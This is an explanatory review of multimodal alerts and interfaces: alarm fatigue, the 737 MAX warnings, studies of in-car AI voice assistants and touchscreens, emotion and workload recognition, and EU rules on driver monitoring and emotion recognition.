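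Disruption to the main task hardly matters for an evacuation alarm, because everybody should stop what they are doing, but it may outweigh the benefit of a reminder to change a filter. An experiment on warnings should therefore report performance on the main task in the seconds after each signal, when a brief lapse is most likely, because an average over the whole session can hide it.

### Missed alarms and alarm fatigue

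People absorbed in a task can fail to notice a sound they would otherwise hear easily. Psychologists call this *inattentional deafness*, and a demanding visual task can cause it. It differs from masking, in which other sounds make the alarm hard to hear. Changing the alarm's pitch or volume can reduce masking, but a pilot concentrating on the instruments may still miss an audible alarm.

Participants in Gaillet and colleagues' experiment missed 0.10% of signals when they had nothing else to do and 11.35% during the piloting tasks. The experiment did not test inattentional deafness alone, because some of the signals were vibrations and the piloting tasks included radio calls. The researchers also counted any response after two seconds as a miss, so participants may have noticed some of the signals they were recorded as missing.

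In the experiment, people missed fewer signals when sound and vibration came together than when they got vibration alone, but not reliably fewer than with sound alone. Pairing would have helped more if the misses had been independent. A pilot who independently missed 10% of sounds and 10% of vibrations would miss both only 1% of the time. The misses were probably not independent, because someone trying to keep a tank from running dry may be too busy to notice either signal.

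Alarm fatigue has a different cause. Hospital staff hear many alarms that need no action, such as those set off when a patient moves or a sensor comes loose. They learn that most alarms do not matter, so over time they respond more slowly, turn the volume down or stop responding, even though they can still hear the alarms.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a patient 1,000 times and the patient is in danger during two of those checks. If the monitor detects 95% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other checks, it will produce on average 1.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

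Sending the same alarms to a vibrating pager would only make the 20 false ones harder to ignore. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about five false alarms, and about 28% of all alarms would be real. But if the hospital did this by making the monitor less sensitive, the monitor might miss more emergencies. A second, independent sensor would be a better check on the alarm because it would add evidence about the patient.

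This is also a reason to be careful with Hancock and colleagues' results. The cadets could safely follow every cue because every cue was right. A nurse who followed every alarm from the monitor in the example would go to the bedside about 11 times for each real emergency.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two crashes show what can happen when one fault sets off warnings to several senses. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea soon after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing 157.

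On both flights, one sensor gave a reading that was much too high for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the other effects of the false reading. The captain's stick shaker went off, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert.

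The stick shaker uses both touch and sound. Fortune (2018) describes it as a loud device that thumps and vibrates the control column to warn that the wings may lose lift. On the Lion Air flight, it started two seconds after take-off and did not stop, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The pilots therefore had to talk to each other and to air traffic control over a false warning.

The signals had a single cause but required different actions. A pilot who believes the wings are about to lose lift should lower the nose. The Ethiopian captain lowered it slightly when the shaking began, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots had to pull it up and disconnect the electric motor that was moving the tail surface. The first officer's instruments still showed the correct speed and altitude, but the crew could not tell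 from the disagreement alerts which side to trust.

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it should not. Its engineers made the tail surface move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not experience the stick shaker or the disagreement alerts. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepted its assessment.

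A US regulation already required alerts to be easy to detect and understand, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". But when NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA, it noted that the agency's guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to consider multiple alerts in assessing pilots' responses. A manufacturer could test each alert separately without learning how a crew would respond to several at once.

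The NTSB found that the alerts could increase the pilots' workload, and that together they did not prompt the crews to start the right procedure when MCAS first moved the tail. It did not blame the alerts alone. The Indonesian investigators' final report, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, also lists reliance on a single sensor, missing maintenance records and weaknesses in how the crew flew and communicated.

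The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The stick shaker ran for that whole flight too. Those pilots noticed the nose-down movements, switched off the electric motor, worked through three checklists and landed safely. Their success shows that a crew could solve the problem despite the warnings, but a safety assessment can't assume that every crew will do so in time.

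### Designing signals that work together

When several alerts arrive together, the operator first needs the one that calls for the most urgent action. The NTSB asked for better tools to prioritize and clarify failure indications. In a plant, a leaking valve might set off alarms for low pressure, low flow and a stopped pump. The interface could show "close valve four" at the top of the screen, play a sound only for that message and list the other alarms below it. If the software cannot identify the cause, it should show that uncertainty, because a wrong instruction presented as certain may be worse than three separate alarms.

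The parts of a redundant alert should start at the same moment, as they did in the experiments by Hancock and Gaillet and their colleagues. Unrelated messages should be further apart, so the filter reminder can wait until the pressure alarm is over. A gap of 50 to 100 milliseconds is known to be bad, and even 200 milliseconds may be too short, because an operator may need several seconds to understand and act on the first message.

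Each signal should also have only one meaning. If the same buzz can mean high pressure, a low battery or an incoming message, the technician has to check a screen every time, and may stop checking after repeated low-battery alerts. Vibration suits simple messages such as "look left", and the drone results suggest pairing more complicated ones with a display that explains them. Using one meaning per signal would not have prevented the false stick-shaker warnings on the 737 MAX, however, because the stick shaker already had a clear meaning and the fault was in the sensor reading that triggered it.

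Sound and vibration together are most useful at the start of an alert. Once the operator acknowledges it, the interface should suppress duplicate signals, for example by stopping both and keeping a written message on the screen. The alarm should sound again if the situation gets worse or a new fault appears, because otherwise the first alert could hide the second. If nobody acknowledges the alert, the interface can make it stronger. In a simulated drone-monitoring task, strengthening the vibration after a miss raised detection more than warning people that a change might be coming.

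## Talking to an AI assistant while driving

A driver who asks the car for the nearest charging point can keep looking at the road, but deciding what to ask and judging the answer still take mental effort. Older in-car voice systems usually required drivers to memorise commands, though each exchange was short. With assistants built on large language models, drivers can use ordinary language and talk for as long as they like, but they have to keep track of the conversation. Research that Monk and colleagues review suggests that speaking interferes with driving more than listening does, so an assistant that keeps asking questions may be more demanding than one that gives a long answer.

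### The Gemini Live road test

In January 2026, Monk and colleagues published a test of Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, on public roads in Bowie, Maryland. Participants drove a Chevrolet for a little over an hour on a route with no highways, few traffic lights and a top speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They did five tasks:

- *Visual navigation only*: follow a map on the car's screen for five minutes, with spoken directions turned off. The map stayed on during the other tasks.
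- *Hands-free call*: phone a researcher and chat for about 90 seconds.
- *Single-turn conversation*: ask Gemini for something and get one reply, which took about 35 seconds.
- *Multi-turn conversation*: talk with Gemini for at least two rounds, which took just over two minutes on average.
- *Memory task*: check spoken sums while remembering a list of words, for at least five minutes.

Drivers tapped the screen twice to start Gemini, so they used touch as well as speech. They also did the vibration version of the detection response task (DRT) and wore eye-tracking glasses.

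The researchers recruited 32 people and excluded six because of poor driving, equipment failure or leaving early. That should leave 26, but the sample they describe has three women and three men in each of four age groups, or 24. They do not explain the difference. All participants were between 18 and 60 and already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

| Task | Missed DRT signals | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average on-road glance |
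|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual navigation only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Gemini, single-turn | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini, multi-turn | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more signals when talking to Gemini than when they only followed the map. They missed almost the same share during a phone call as with Gemini. Longer conversations did not raise the miss rate, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes.

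The drivers do not seem to have noticed the extra load. Their median rating for mental demand was 1 out of 5 for all three of the map, the call and Gemini. Monk and colleagues say the ratings generally matched the objective results, but they matched mainly for the memory task, which drivers rated at 4.5.

### Glance limits and what they miss

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has guidelines for tasks that drivers do by looking at and touching a built-in screen. They limit a single glance away from the road to 2 seconds and the total time looking away during a task to 12 seconds. The car industry's guidelines have the same 2-second limit but allow a total of 20 seconds. NHTSA planned to cover voice interfaces in a later phase but has not published guidelines for them, so researchers use the screen limits instead.

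The average glance was well under 2 seconds in all five tasks, but an average of 0.7 seconds could still include some dangerously long glances, and the paper does not report the share that exceeded the 2-second limit. A task meets the 12-second limit if at least 85% of drivers keep their total glance time below it. Only single-turn conversations with Gemini met this limit, although the average for multi-turn conversations was also below 12 seconds. Both kinds of conversation and the phone call met the industry's 20-second limit.

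The total depends heavily on how long a task lasts. Drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of a single-turn exchange, compared with about 8% of a multi-turn one and 5.5% of the time with the map alone. The single-turn task passed the 12-second test and the multi-turn task failed it, even though the single-turn task took more of the driver's visual attention per minute. The two taps needed to start Gemini probably explain part of this difference, because they take up a larger share of a short exchange.

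Monk and colleagues argue that the totals matter less because drivers looked back at the road for long enough between glances. They cite research suggesting that 6 seconds is enough to rebuild awareness of the traffic. In single-turn conversations, looks back at the road fell short of this, at 3.9 seconds. Glances also seem to have been coded only as on or off the screen, so an "on-road" glance could include a look at a mirror or the speedometer.

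The memory task shows most clearly why glances alone are a poor way to judge voice interfaces. Of the five tasks, it had the shortest glances at the screen and the longest at the road, so a regulator who looked only at average glance length would rank it safest. But drivers missed more than half the DRT signals while doing it.

### Do the results support "safe deployment"?

The paper concludes that assistants like Gemini Live are about as demanding for drivers as low-risk hands-free benchmarks, "supporting their safe deployment in the driving environment". This conclusion depends on the claims that talking to Gemini is about as demanding as a hands-free call and that hands-free calls do not raise crash risk.

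The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The miss rates for Gemini and the phone call differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Based on the published statistics, the true rate for single-turn conversations could plausibly be from about 4 points below the rate for calls to 7 points above it, which rules out a very large difference but not a modest one. Monk and colleagues also acknowledge that the DRT is poor at distinguishing between moderately difficult tasks.

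The results less clearly support the paper's claim that both single-turn and multi-turn conversations with Gemini were less demanding than the memory task. Only multi-turn conversations had a reliably lower miss rate, and neither kind had reliably different response times from the memory task.

Miss rates were also high in every condition. Drivers missed more than a quarter of the signals when they had only the map to follow, compared with about 4% in manual driving in another study mentioned earlier. The tasks still differed, but the high baseline makes "comparable to a phone call" less reassuring. Every condition included a map, so the results do not show how much load Gemini adds to driving without one.

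Google paid for the study, helped plan it and had a say in whether to submit it for publication. Two of the five authors work at Google, and the other three work for Exponent, the consultancy Google hired to run the assessment. This does not make the measurements wrong, and the paper discloses Google's role. But the finding that the product is no worse than a phone call suits Google, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

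A repeat could also measure braking, following distance and responses to real hazards, none of which the paper reports. It should include older drivers, heavier traffic and people who rarely use voice assistants. In one respect the test was harder than normal use, because participants could not choose when to talk, for example by waiting for a red light, as a driver might normally do.

### Conversation and crash risk

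The second claim has divided researchers for years. In *Measuring Cognitive Distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and Turrill rated common driving tasks on a scale from 1, for driving without distraction, to 5, for the same kind of memory task that Monk and colleagues used. They found that phone conversations and speech-to-text systems were cognitively demanding and impaired drivers' performance, and concluded that hands-free systems still carry risk.

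Monk and colleagues' own results are consistent with much of this, since drivers missed many more signals when they talked. Monk and colleagues also cite a 2018 meta-analysis of experiments in which conversation slowed drivers' reactions to hazards and reduced the share of targets they detected. Talking to a passenger had about the same effect as talking on the phone.

The evidence on the other side comes from naturalistic studies. Researchers record people's everyday driving and compare what they were doing before crashes and near-crashes with what they do the rest of the time. Several large naturalistic studies found no increase in risk from conversation. Gregory Fitch, one of the Google authors, led one of them, a 2013 study.

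Researchers who trust the crash data explain the disagreement by saying that drivers adapt by slowing down, leaving more space or not talking when the road gets difficult, whereas an experimenter usually tells them when to talk. Conversation may also keep a bored driver alert. The same naturalistic methods do show higher risk when drivers look at or handle a device, so those methods can detect a dangerous activity.

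Those who give more weight to the experiments can reply that drivers choose when to make calls. Suppose drivers call only on quiet roads, where the crash risk is half the average. If talking doubled their risk, they would be back at the average, and a simple comparison would show no effect. Comparing calls only with driving in similar conditions would help, but researchers cannot match everything a driver notices before deciding to call. Leaving more space also does little for a driver who fails to notice a child stepping into the road.

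The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because conversation can make drivers slower to notice things without measurably increasing crashes if they choose carefully when to talk. The naturalistic findings are good evidence that talking is less dangerous than handling a phone, but weaker evidence about AI assistants, because nobody knows whether drivers will use assistants at the same times, or for as long, as they use phones. An assistant that starts conversations itself would also give drivers less choice about when to talk.

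### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

One experiment suggests that an assistant could even improve driving. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 people with an average age of 24 in a moving simulator. Each drove for about 15 minutes without an assistant, with one that only played scripted remarks, and with one based on ChatGPT. Each drive included four annoying or dangerous events, such as a car cutting in or a dog crossing the road.

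Drivers' lane position varied about 16% less with ChatGPT than in either other condition. They also accelerated and braked more steadily, and 25 of the 39 people who gave a valid answer liked this version best.

Steadier driving is not necessarily safer, though. Drivers can keep their lane steadily yet respond worse to hazards, as they did in Horrey and Wickens's study. Bond and colleagues did not report how quickly people reacted to the hazards or measure cognitive load with a side task. They also calculated 21 driving measures and found differences in only four. Chance is unlikely to explain the strongest of these, but the results do not show a general improvement.

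The study also provides little evidence about the effects of requiring drivers to talk, because they decided whether and when to speak to the assistant, and a few never did. A human operator played the same sympathetic remarks after each incident in both assistant conditions, so those parts were not live conversation. The assistant also did not adequately handle about 35% of requests, partly because of speech recognition errors and a poor internet connection.

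Relief from boredom may explain some of the benefit, since the drive had no turns. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which conversation with a language model kept drivers vigilant when automated driving left them too little to do. It also describes research on voice assistant style, which found that natural conversation is not always safe. Conversation could therefore be harmful at a busy junction even if it helps on an empty motorway.

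### The touchscreen alternative

Drivers who don't use speech often have to use a touchscreen. *Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington and Toyota Research Institute paper, reports that drivers using touchscreens weaved 41.9% more in a simulator study of 16 people. Frank (2026) later repeated the figure in *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study*.

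The effect on the average driver was smaller. Mean distance from the road's centreline rose by about 14%, from 0.355 to 0.406 metres, when drivers used the screen. The 41.9% matches the rise in the standard deviation, from 0.086 to 0.122 metres. As the paper reports it, this seems to measure how much the drivers differed from one another, not how much each one weaved. The news report repeated a confusion from the paper's summary, which calls the 41.9% an increase in lateral deviation.

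The glance results are more worrying. Without any extra mental task, drivers' glances away from the road averaged 1.2 seconds, and 16% lasted more than 2 seconds. Drivers using Gemini Live had much shorter glances on average, but the two studies used different roads, tasks and ways of measuring glances. Shen and colleagues also had people tap one target after another, which takes more attention than changing the temperature once.

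When drivers also had to remember numbers, their glances shortened to 0.89 seconds and only 7.2% exceeded 2 seconds. The drivers also took 20% longer to hit each target. Shen and colleagues warn that the shorter glances do not mean safer driving. As in the Gemini Live study, drivers under the heaviest mental load scored best on the usual visual measure.

*A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study in which larger buttons made selection about 0.3 seconds faster but spread the controls over more pages. Speech could be most useful for the functions on those later pages, because the driver can ask for them without searching.

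In 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* announced that the agency would seek approval to study how voice interfaces affect distraction and cognitive workload. According to Consumer Reports' *CR comments to NHTSA on proposed information collection*, participants will do three tasks by both voice and touchscreen, and a fourth by voice only. Consumer Reports objects that the plan does not clearly include driving with no other task. Without that baseline, the study could show that voice is better than touch, but not how distracting either one is. Consumer Reports also warns that testing people on systems they already know will probably understate the effort of dealing with recognition errors.

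Europe has put more emphasis on physical controls. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, began assessing the design of controls under its 2026 rules. Cars score better if they have physical controls for basic functions such as the indicators, hazard lights, windscreen wipers, horn and emergency call. Manufacturers want high ratings, although the scheme is not a law and does not ban touchscreens. A driver can find a familiar stalk by touch and use it without speaking, even if speech recognition fails.

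### Assistants that can also see

Drivers in the ChatGPT study asked the assistant 63 times for help with the road. One asked whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. The assistant had no camera, so it could not assess the traffic. A confident wrong answer to such a question could cause a crash, even if asking it took almost no mental effort.

Some newer systems also use visual information. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) describes a spoken navigation assistant that received screenshots of the car's central display so that people could refer to what was on it. The 21 participants sat in a parked car, so the study could show how they phrased their requests but not whether they could make them safely while driving.

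In *Speak to the City*, Parchami, Saberpour and colleagues (2026) combined speech with head direction so that passengers could ask about buildings outside. Forty-six people wore virtual-reality headsets in a parked car and watched journeys filmed around Stuttgart. Because people often look at something before they speak, the software checked buildings that had been in view up to five seconds before each question. A car moving at 45 kilometres an hour travels about 62 metres in five seconds, so the building may already be behind it when the passenger asks.

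The system's first choice was right 83.3% of the time, and one of its first two was right 87.7% of the time. Asking the user to pick between the top two would therefore fix only about a quarter of its mistakes. That accuracy may be good enough for answering a passenger's question about a restaurant, but it would be a poor basis for an instruction to the car.

The researchers designed the system for passengers. A driver using it would have to look at the building, which would bring back some of the visual demand that speech is meant to remove. A camera facing the road would not require the driver to look away, and it could give the assistant some of the information needed to answer a question about overtaking. Neither of these 2026 studies tested such a camera with a person driving a moving car.

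## Recognising the user's emotions and workload

An in-car assistant would be safer if it stopped talking whenever the driver was busy, but it would have to estimate how busy the driver is. Some developers want to do this with the cameras and microphones that a multimodal interface already has. Others hope to detect emotions such as anger or fear from the face, voice, words or body signals, which is called affect recognition.

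### From a face to a changed display

Suppose a camera above a valve panel records a technician's face, and the interface shows fewer readings when the technician seems overloaded. The software goes through four steps:

1. *Features*: it turns the recording into measurements, such as how far the eyelids are open or how fast the head moves. A microphone can add pitch, loudness and the words spoken, and body sensors can add heart rate or sweating.
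2. *Label or score*: a trained model turns the features into a label, such as "angry", or a score, such as 0.8 for overload.
3. *Rule*: a program compares the result with a threshold.
4. *Adaptation*: if the score is above the threshold, the interface changes, for example by hiding secondary readings or postponing a reminder.

Software can fail both at detecting facial movements and at inferring emotions from them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software for detecting individual facial movements agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time in ideal laboratory images. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer software is probably better, but even software that detected every scowl couldn't reliably tell whether someone was angry, because people also scowl when they are concentrating. When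 a speaker's words and tone suggest different emotions, AI models tend to favour the words.

### What researchers can check

Emotion, cognitive load, drowsiness and distraction are different states, and researchers can establish the truth about some of them much better than others.

| State | What researchers can compare the estimate with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Where the driver is looking | Misses drivers who watch the road but think about something else |
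| Drowsiness | Long eyelid closures, brain waves, the person's own rating | Sleepy and relaxed people can look alike |
| Cognitive load | Task difficulty, questionnaires, missed signals in a side task | The measures often disagree |
| Emotion | What the person reports or what observers judge | No objective measure identifies an emotion |

Emotion is the hardest user state to verify. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on a person's judgement of the emotion, and a recogniser's accuracy is how often it agrees with that judgement. If observers label a tired technician as sad, a model trained on their labels will repeat the mistake, and a test based on the same labels will count it as correct.

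Confusing drowsiness with overload can also lead an interface to adapt in the wrong way. An overloaded operator may need fewer messages. If the interface treats every slow response as overload, it could cut messages to a drowsy operator, who may need more to do, and make the job even duller.

### Do faces reveal emotions?

Facial expressions indicate emotion less reliably than many people assume. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six emotions and concluded that there is a real but weak link between the emotions and their expected expressions, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. People made the expected expression in about 22% of emotional events, so a system that relied on it alone would miss nearly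 four in five.

Designers also need to know how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion associated with it, and most of the studies did not report this. Without that figure, nobody can calculate the chance that a scowling operator is angry. That chance may be low in a control room, where operators concentrate for much of their shift and may scowl as they do so.

Other researchers find more consistency. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each of 16 expressions tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sports events, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 world regions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, people in six countries matched certain expressions to the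 same 12 emotion concepts, including anger, fear and joy.

These findings contradict Barrett's less than they seem to. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often mix up three questions: what faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others react to a face regardless of what the person feels. People can agree that a face looks happy even when the person is not. Similarly, a wedding guest may smile out of politeness, so the link between smiles and weddings is weak evidence of how any one guest feels.

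In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring the feelings themselves. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos and reporting how they felt. When they averaged facial expressions across many people, they could predict quite well the average feeling a video produced, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single person's recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan.

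An interface has only one person's face to read. The lower figures don't quite test how well it could read that person, because the researchers compared each face with what other viewers reported feeling, and a face may match its owner's feelings better than a stranger's. But the researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, which a technician working alone has no reason to do. Some of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition models.

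The two sides also explain mismatches between emotion and expression differently. Supporters of basic emotions believe that each emotion has a typical expression, which people often hide or exaggerate for social reasons. Barrett and others think expressions of the same emotion naturally vary with the person and the situation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports variation even among actors. It makes little difference to an interface which side is right, because the camera records a smile either way when an annoyed technician smiles at a supervisor.

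Culture is another source of error. Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on American faces did worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa, largely because people in Japan showed many emotions less intensely. Adjusting for intensity improved the predictions considerably. Without that adjustment, an in-car system trained on American drivers could underestimate a Japanese driver's distress.

### Recognising emotion in new people

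A product has to work for people whose faces were not in its training data. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, tested this with 110 students who watched clips meant to produce disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no emotion. Ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras recorded their faces, including changes in blood flow and temperature that people cannot see. For each student, the researchers trained a model on the other 109.

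The model identified the type of clip 43.65% of the time, which is less than half but above the 20% expected from guessing. It did best on sexual desire (about 60%) and worst on amusement (about 34%). This is clear evidence that faces carry some information about specific emotions, and the researchers argue that this information goes beyond how pleasant or exciting the clip was.

Some of those errors may not come from the model, because the students reported the intended emotion only about 71% of the time. The conditions were otherwise unusually easy, since the students kept their heads on a chin rest and nobody wore glasses, which would have covered part of the face. In a plant, the technician would be moving about in safety glasses, and the model would have to choose among more than five possibilities. Adding voice and words might help, but not while the technician is watching a gauge in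 silence.

### Recognising workload with a webcam

Workload is a more promising target because researchers can at least control how hard a task is. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) asked 72 people to do four piloting-style tasks at once, at low, moderate and high difficulty. A standard webcam recorded their faces, and software measured head, pupil, eyelid and mouth movements in one-minute windows.

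| How Sale and colleagues trained the model | Accuracy from facial movement | Accuracy from task performance |
|---|---|---|
| On other windows from the same group of people | 85% | 55% |
| On other people only | 43% | 51% |
| On 2 windows per difficulty level from the same person | 50% | 44% |
| On 11 windows per difficulty level from the same person | 73% | 51% |

Guessing would give 33%. For a new user, the webcam was only slightly better than chance, and less useful than recording how well the person did the tasks. The 85% figure may also be too high, because neighbouring windows shared half their footage and a model can score well if it has already trained on part of a test window.

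Training on each user's own data helped greatly on average, but accuracy with 11 windows ranged from 23% to 98% between people. This training also requires examples of the user under high load, and a car maker could hardly ask each buyer to spend several minutes overloaded on a public road before the system worked. Training on a separate two-minute session before the main task gave only 37% accuracy in the main task.

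It is also unclear how much of the signal reflected mental load. The harder versions had more radio messages to answer, and Sale and colleagues think this explains why people's mouths moved more. People also looked down more often, probably towards the keyboard and the lower part of the display. A model could therefore be detecting talking and looking down instead of mental load, so it might classify a driver chatting to a voice assistant on an empty road as overloaded.

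### Why the reported accuracies differ so much

Some studies report much higher figures. In *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Assessing Cognitive Load and Stress*, Baressi Šegota, Etinger and colleagues combined brain, heart and skin signals with signs of emotion from people working with robots. They tested each person with a model trained on everyone else. The models classified stress levels correctly 94% of the time, and their predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in NASA-TLX scores.

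That is a remarkable result for new people, especially since two people can rate the same task quite differently. It may be partly because the model also received information about the task. If most participants rated the harder tasks higher, the model could have predicted much of the ratings from the task alone. Running the same test with only the task information would show how much the sensors added.

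*Multimodal Assessment of Pilot Cognitive Workload Using ECG and Eye-Tracking Features* reports 95.9% accuracy at distinguishing three levels of workload in simulated flight. A buyer should ask whether a figure like this comes from tests on pilots who were not in the training data. In Sale and colleagues' data, accuracy was 42 percentage points lower for people outside the training data than for people in it.

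Some modalities also contribute more than others. In Hu and Sukthankar's *Multimodal Fusion Networks for Workload Modeling*, which used recordings of 100 people at three levels of load, heart signals alone gave 43% accuracy and eye tracking alone gave 64%. A simple combination of the two reached 67%, and the best fusion method reached 71%. As in the *REVELIO* study, eye tracking contributed most to the accuracy. The researchers divided the data at random, which can put data from the same person in both the training and test sets, so accuracy on new people might be lower.

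### Why most overload alarms could be false

Overload detectors can have the same problem as the hospital monitor described earlier, because overload may also be rare. Suppose a driver is overloaded in 2% of minutes, and the detector catches 90% of those minutes (its sensitivity) and stays quiet in 90% of the others (its specificity).

In 1,000 minutes of driving, the driver is overloaded for 20. The detector catches 18 of them, but it also raises a false alarm in 98 (10%) of the other 980 minutes. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16%, are therefore correct.

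If participants in an experiment were overloaded half the time, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Researchers usually divide their sessions fairly evenly between easy and hard tasks, so their results may not show this problem.

Reducing false alarms would increase the share of correct alarms far more than reducing misses. Raising sensitivity to 99% would make only about 17% of alarms correct, whereas raising specificity to 99% would make about 65% correct. Designers could also require two alarms in a row, which would make about 62% of alarms correct if errors in successive minutes were independent. But low sun that confuses the camera in one minute will probably still be there in the next, and waiting for a second alarm delays the response.

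### How adaptation can go wrong

An interface that changes in response to each alarm would therefore often change for no good reason. Whether this matters depends on the change. If the operator was not overloaded, postponing a reminder about a filter does little harm, but hiding a pressure reading could do a lot.

Hiding information is risky even when the detector is right. A technician is most likely to be overloaded in an emergency, when a reading that is normally unimportant may explain what has gone wrong. An interface that shows only the three most urgent alarms might hide the one that identifies the cause.

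Readings will also keep disappearing and returning if the workload score hovers around the threshold, for example between 0.68 and 0.72 when the threshold is 0.7. The adaptation can itself cause this, because simplifying the display lowers the technician's load and therefore the score, which brings back the full display and raises the load again. Engineers can reduce the problem by simplifying the display at one threshold, such as 0.8, restoring it only below a lower one, such as 0.5, and setting a minimum time between changes.

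Users may also misunderstand the change. If a list of eight alarms shrinks to three, the technician may think that five faults have cleared. A label saying "5 alarms hidden" and a button to restore them would help, although reading the label takes some attention. It is safer still to keep critical readings in the same place and adapt only the less important ones.

Adaptive interfaces have helped operators in some experiments. In the simulated drone-monitoring task described earlier, strengthening a vibration after a miss raised detection more than an advance warning did. The interface could record misses directly, so it did not need to estimate the operator's mental state. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used operators' body signals to trigger assistance in a simulated drone task, and performance improved.

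Good evidence for adapting to workload would also require a comparison with participants who get the same help all the time or at random moments, because the help may be useful whenever it comes. If those participants do just as well, the designer can leave out the workload detector. Sale and colleagues suggest adaptive interfaces as a use for their webcam method but did not test one.

### Driver monitoring in new cars

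European rules for cars focus on drowsiness and distraction, which are easier to check than workload or emotion. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, every new car has needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024. The system can detect drowsiness from steering behaviour, without a camera. The regulation also requires a distraction warning, in newly approved models from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026.

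The distraction system must warn drivers who look down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 kilometres an hour. At 20 to 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is 6 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. The 3.5-second limit is well above the 2 seconds that US guidelines allow for a single glance, and a driver could take a series of three-second glances at a phone without triggering the required warning.

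The rules do not cover a driver who watches the road while thinking hard about something else, as drivers did during the memory task in the Gemini Live road test.

Euro NCAP's safety ratings go beyond the legal minimum by rewarding cars that track the driver's eyes and head directly. The 2026 rules also give credit for detecting signs of impairment and for adjusting driver-assistance systems to the driver's state. For example, a car might give a collision warning earlier when the driver is looking away. This adaptation is sensible as long as it does not add many unnecessary warnings, because a mistaken estimate of the driver's state then only makes a real warning come a little early.

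### The law on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. As of 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists this among nine prohibited practices. The Act classifies emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk, so companies may use it there if they meet extra requirements.

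One reason for the ban is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. The scientific reasons the Act cites, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues named the same three shortcomings in 2019.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as the face or voice. An employer may therefore use software to detect anger in a worker's written messages, but not in their tone of voice. The Commission's guidelines also distinguish measurement from inference. Detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect fatigue in professional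 drivers or pilots.

The safety exception is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it covers protecting life and health but not property, and that an employer must have an explicit need for the system and may not reuse the data for other purposes. General monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify. Medical uses such as therapy require a certified medical device.

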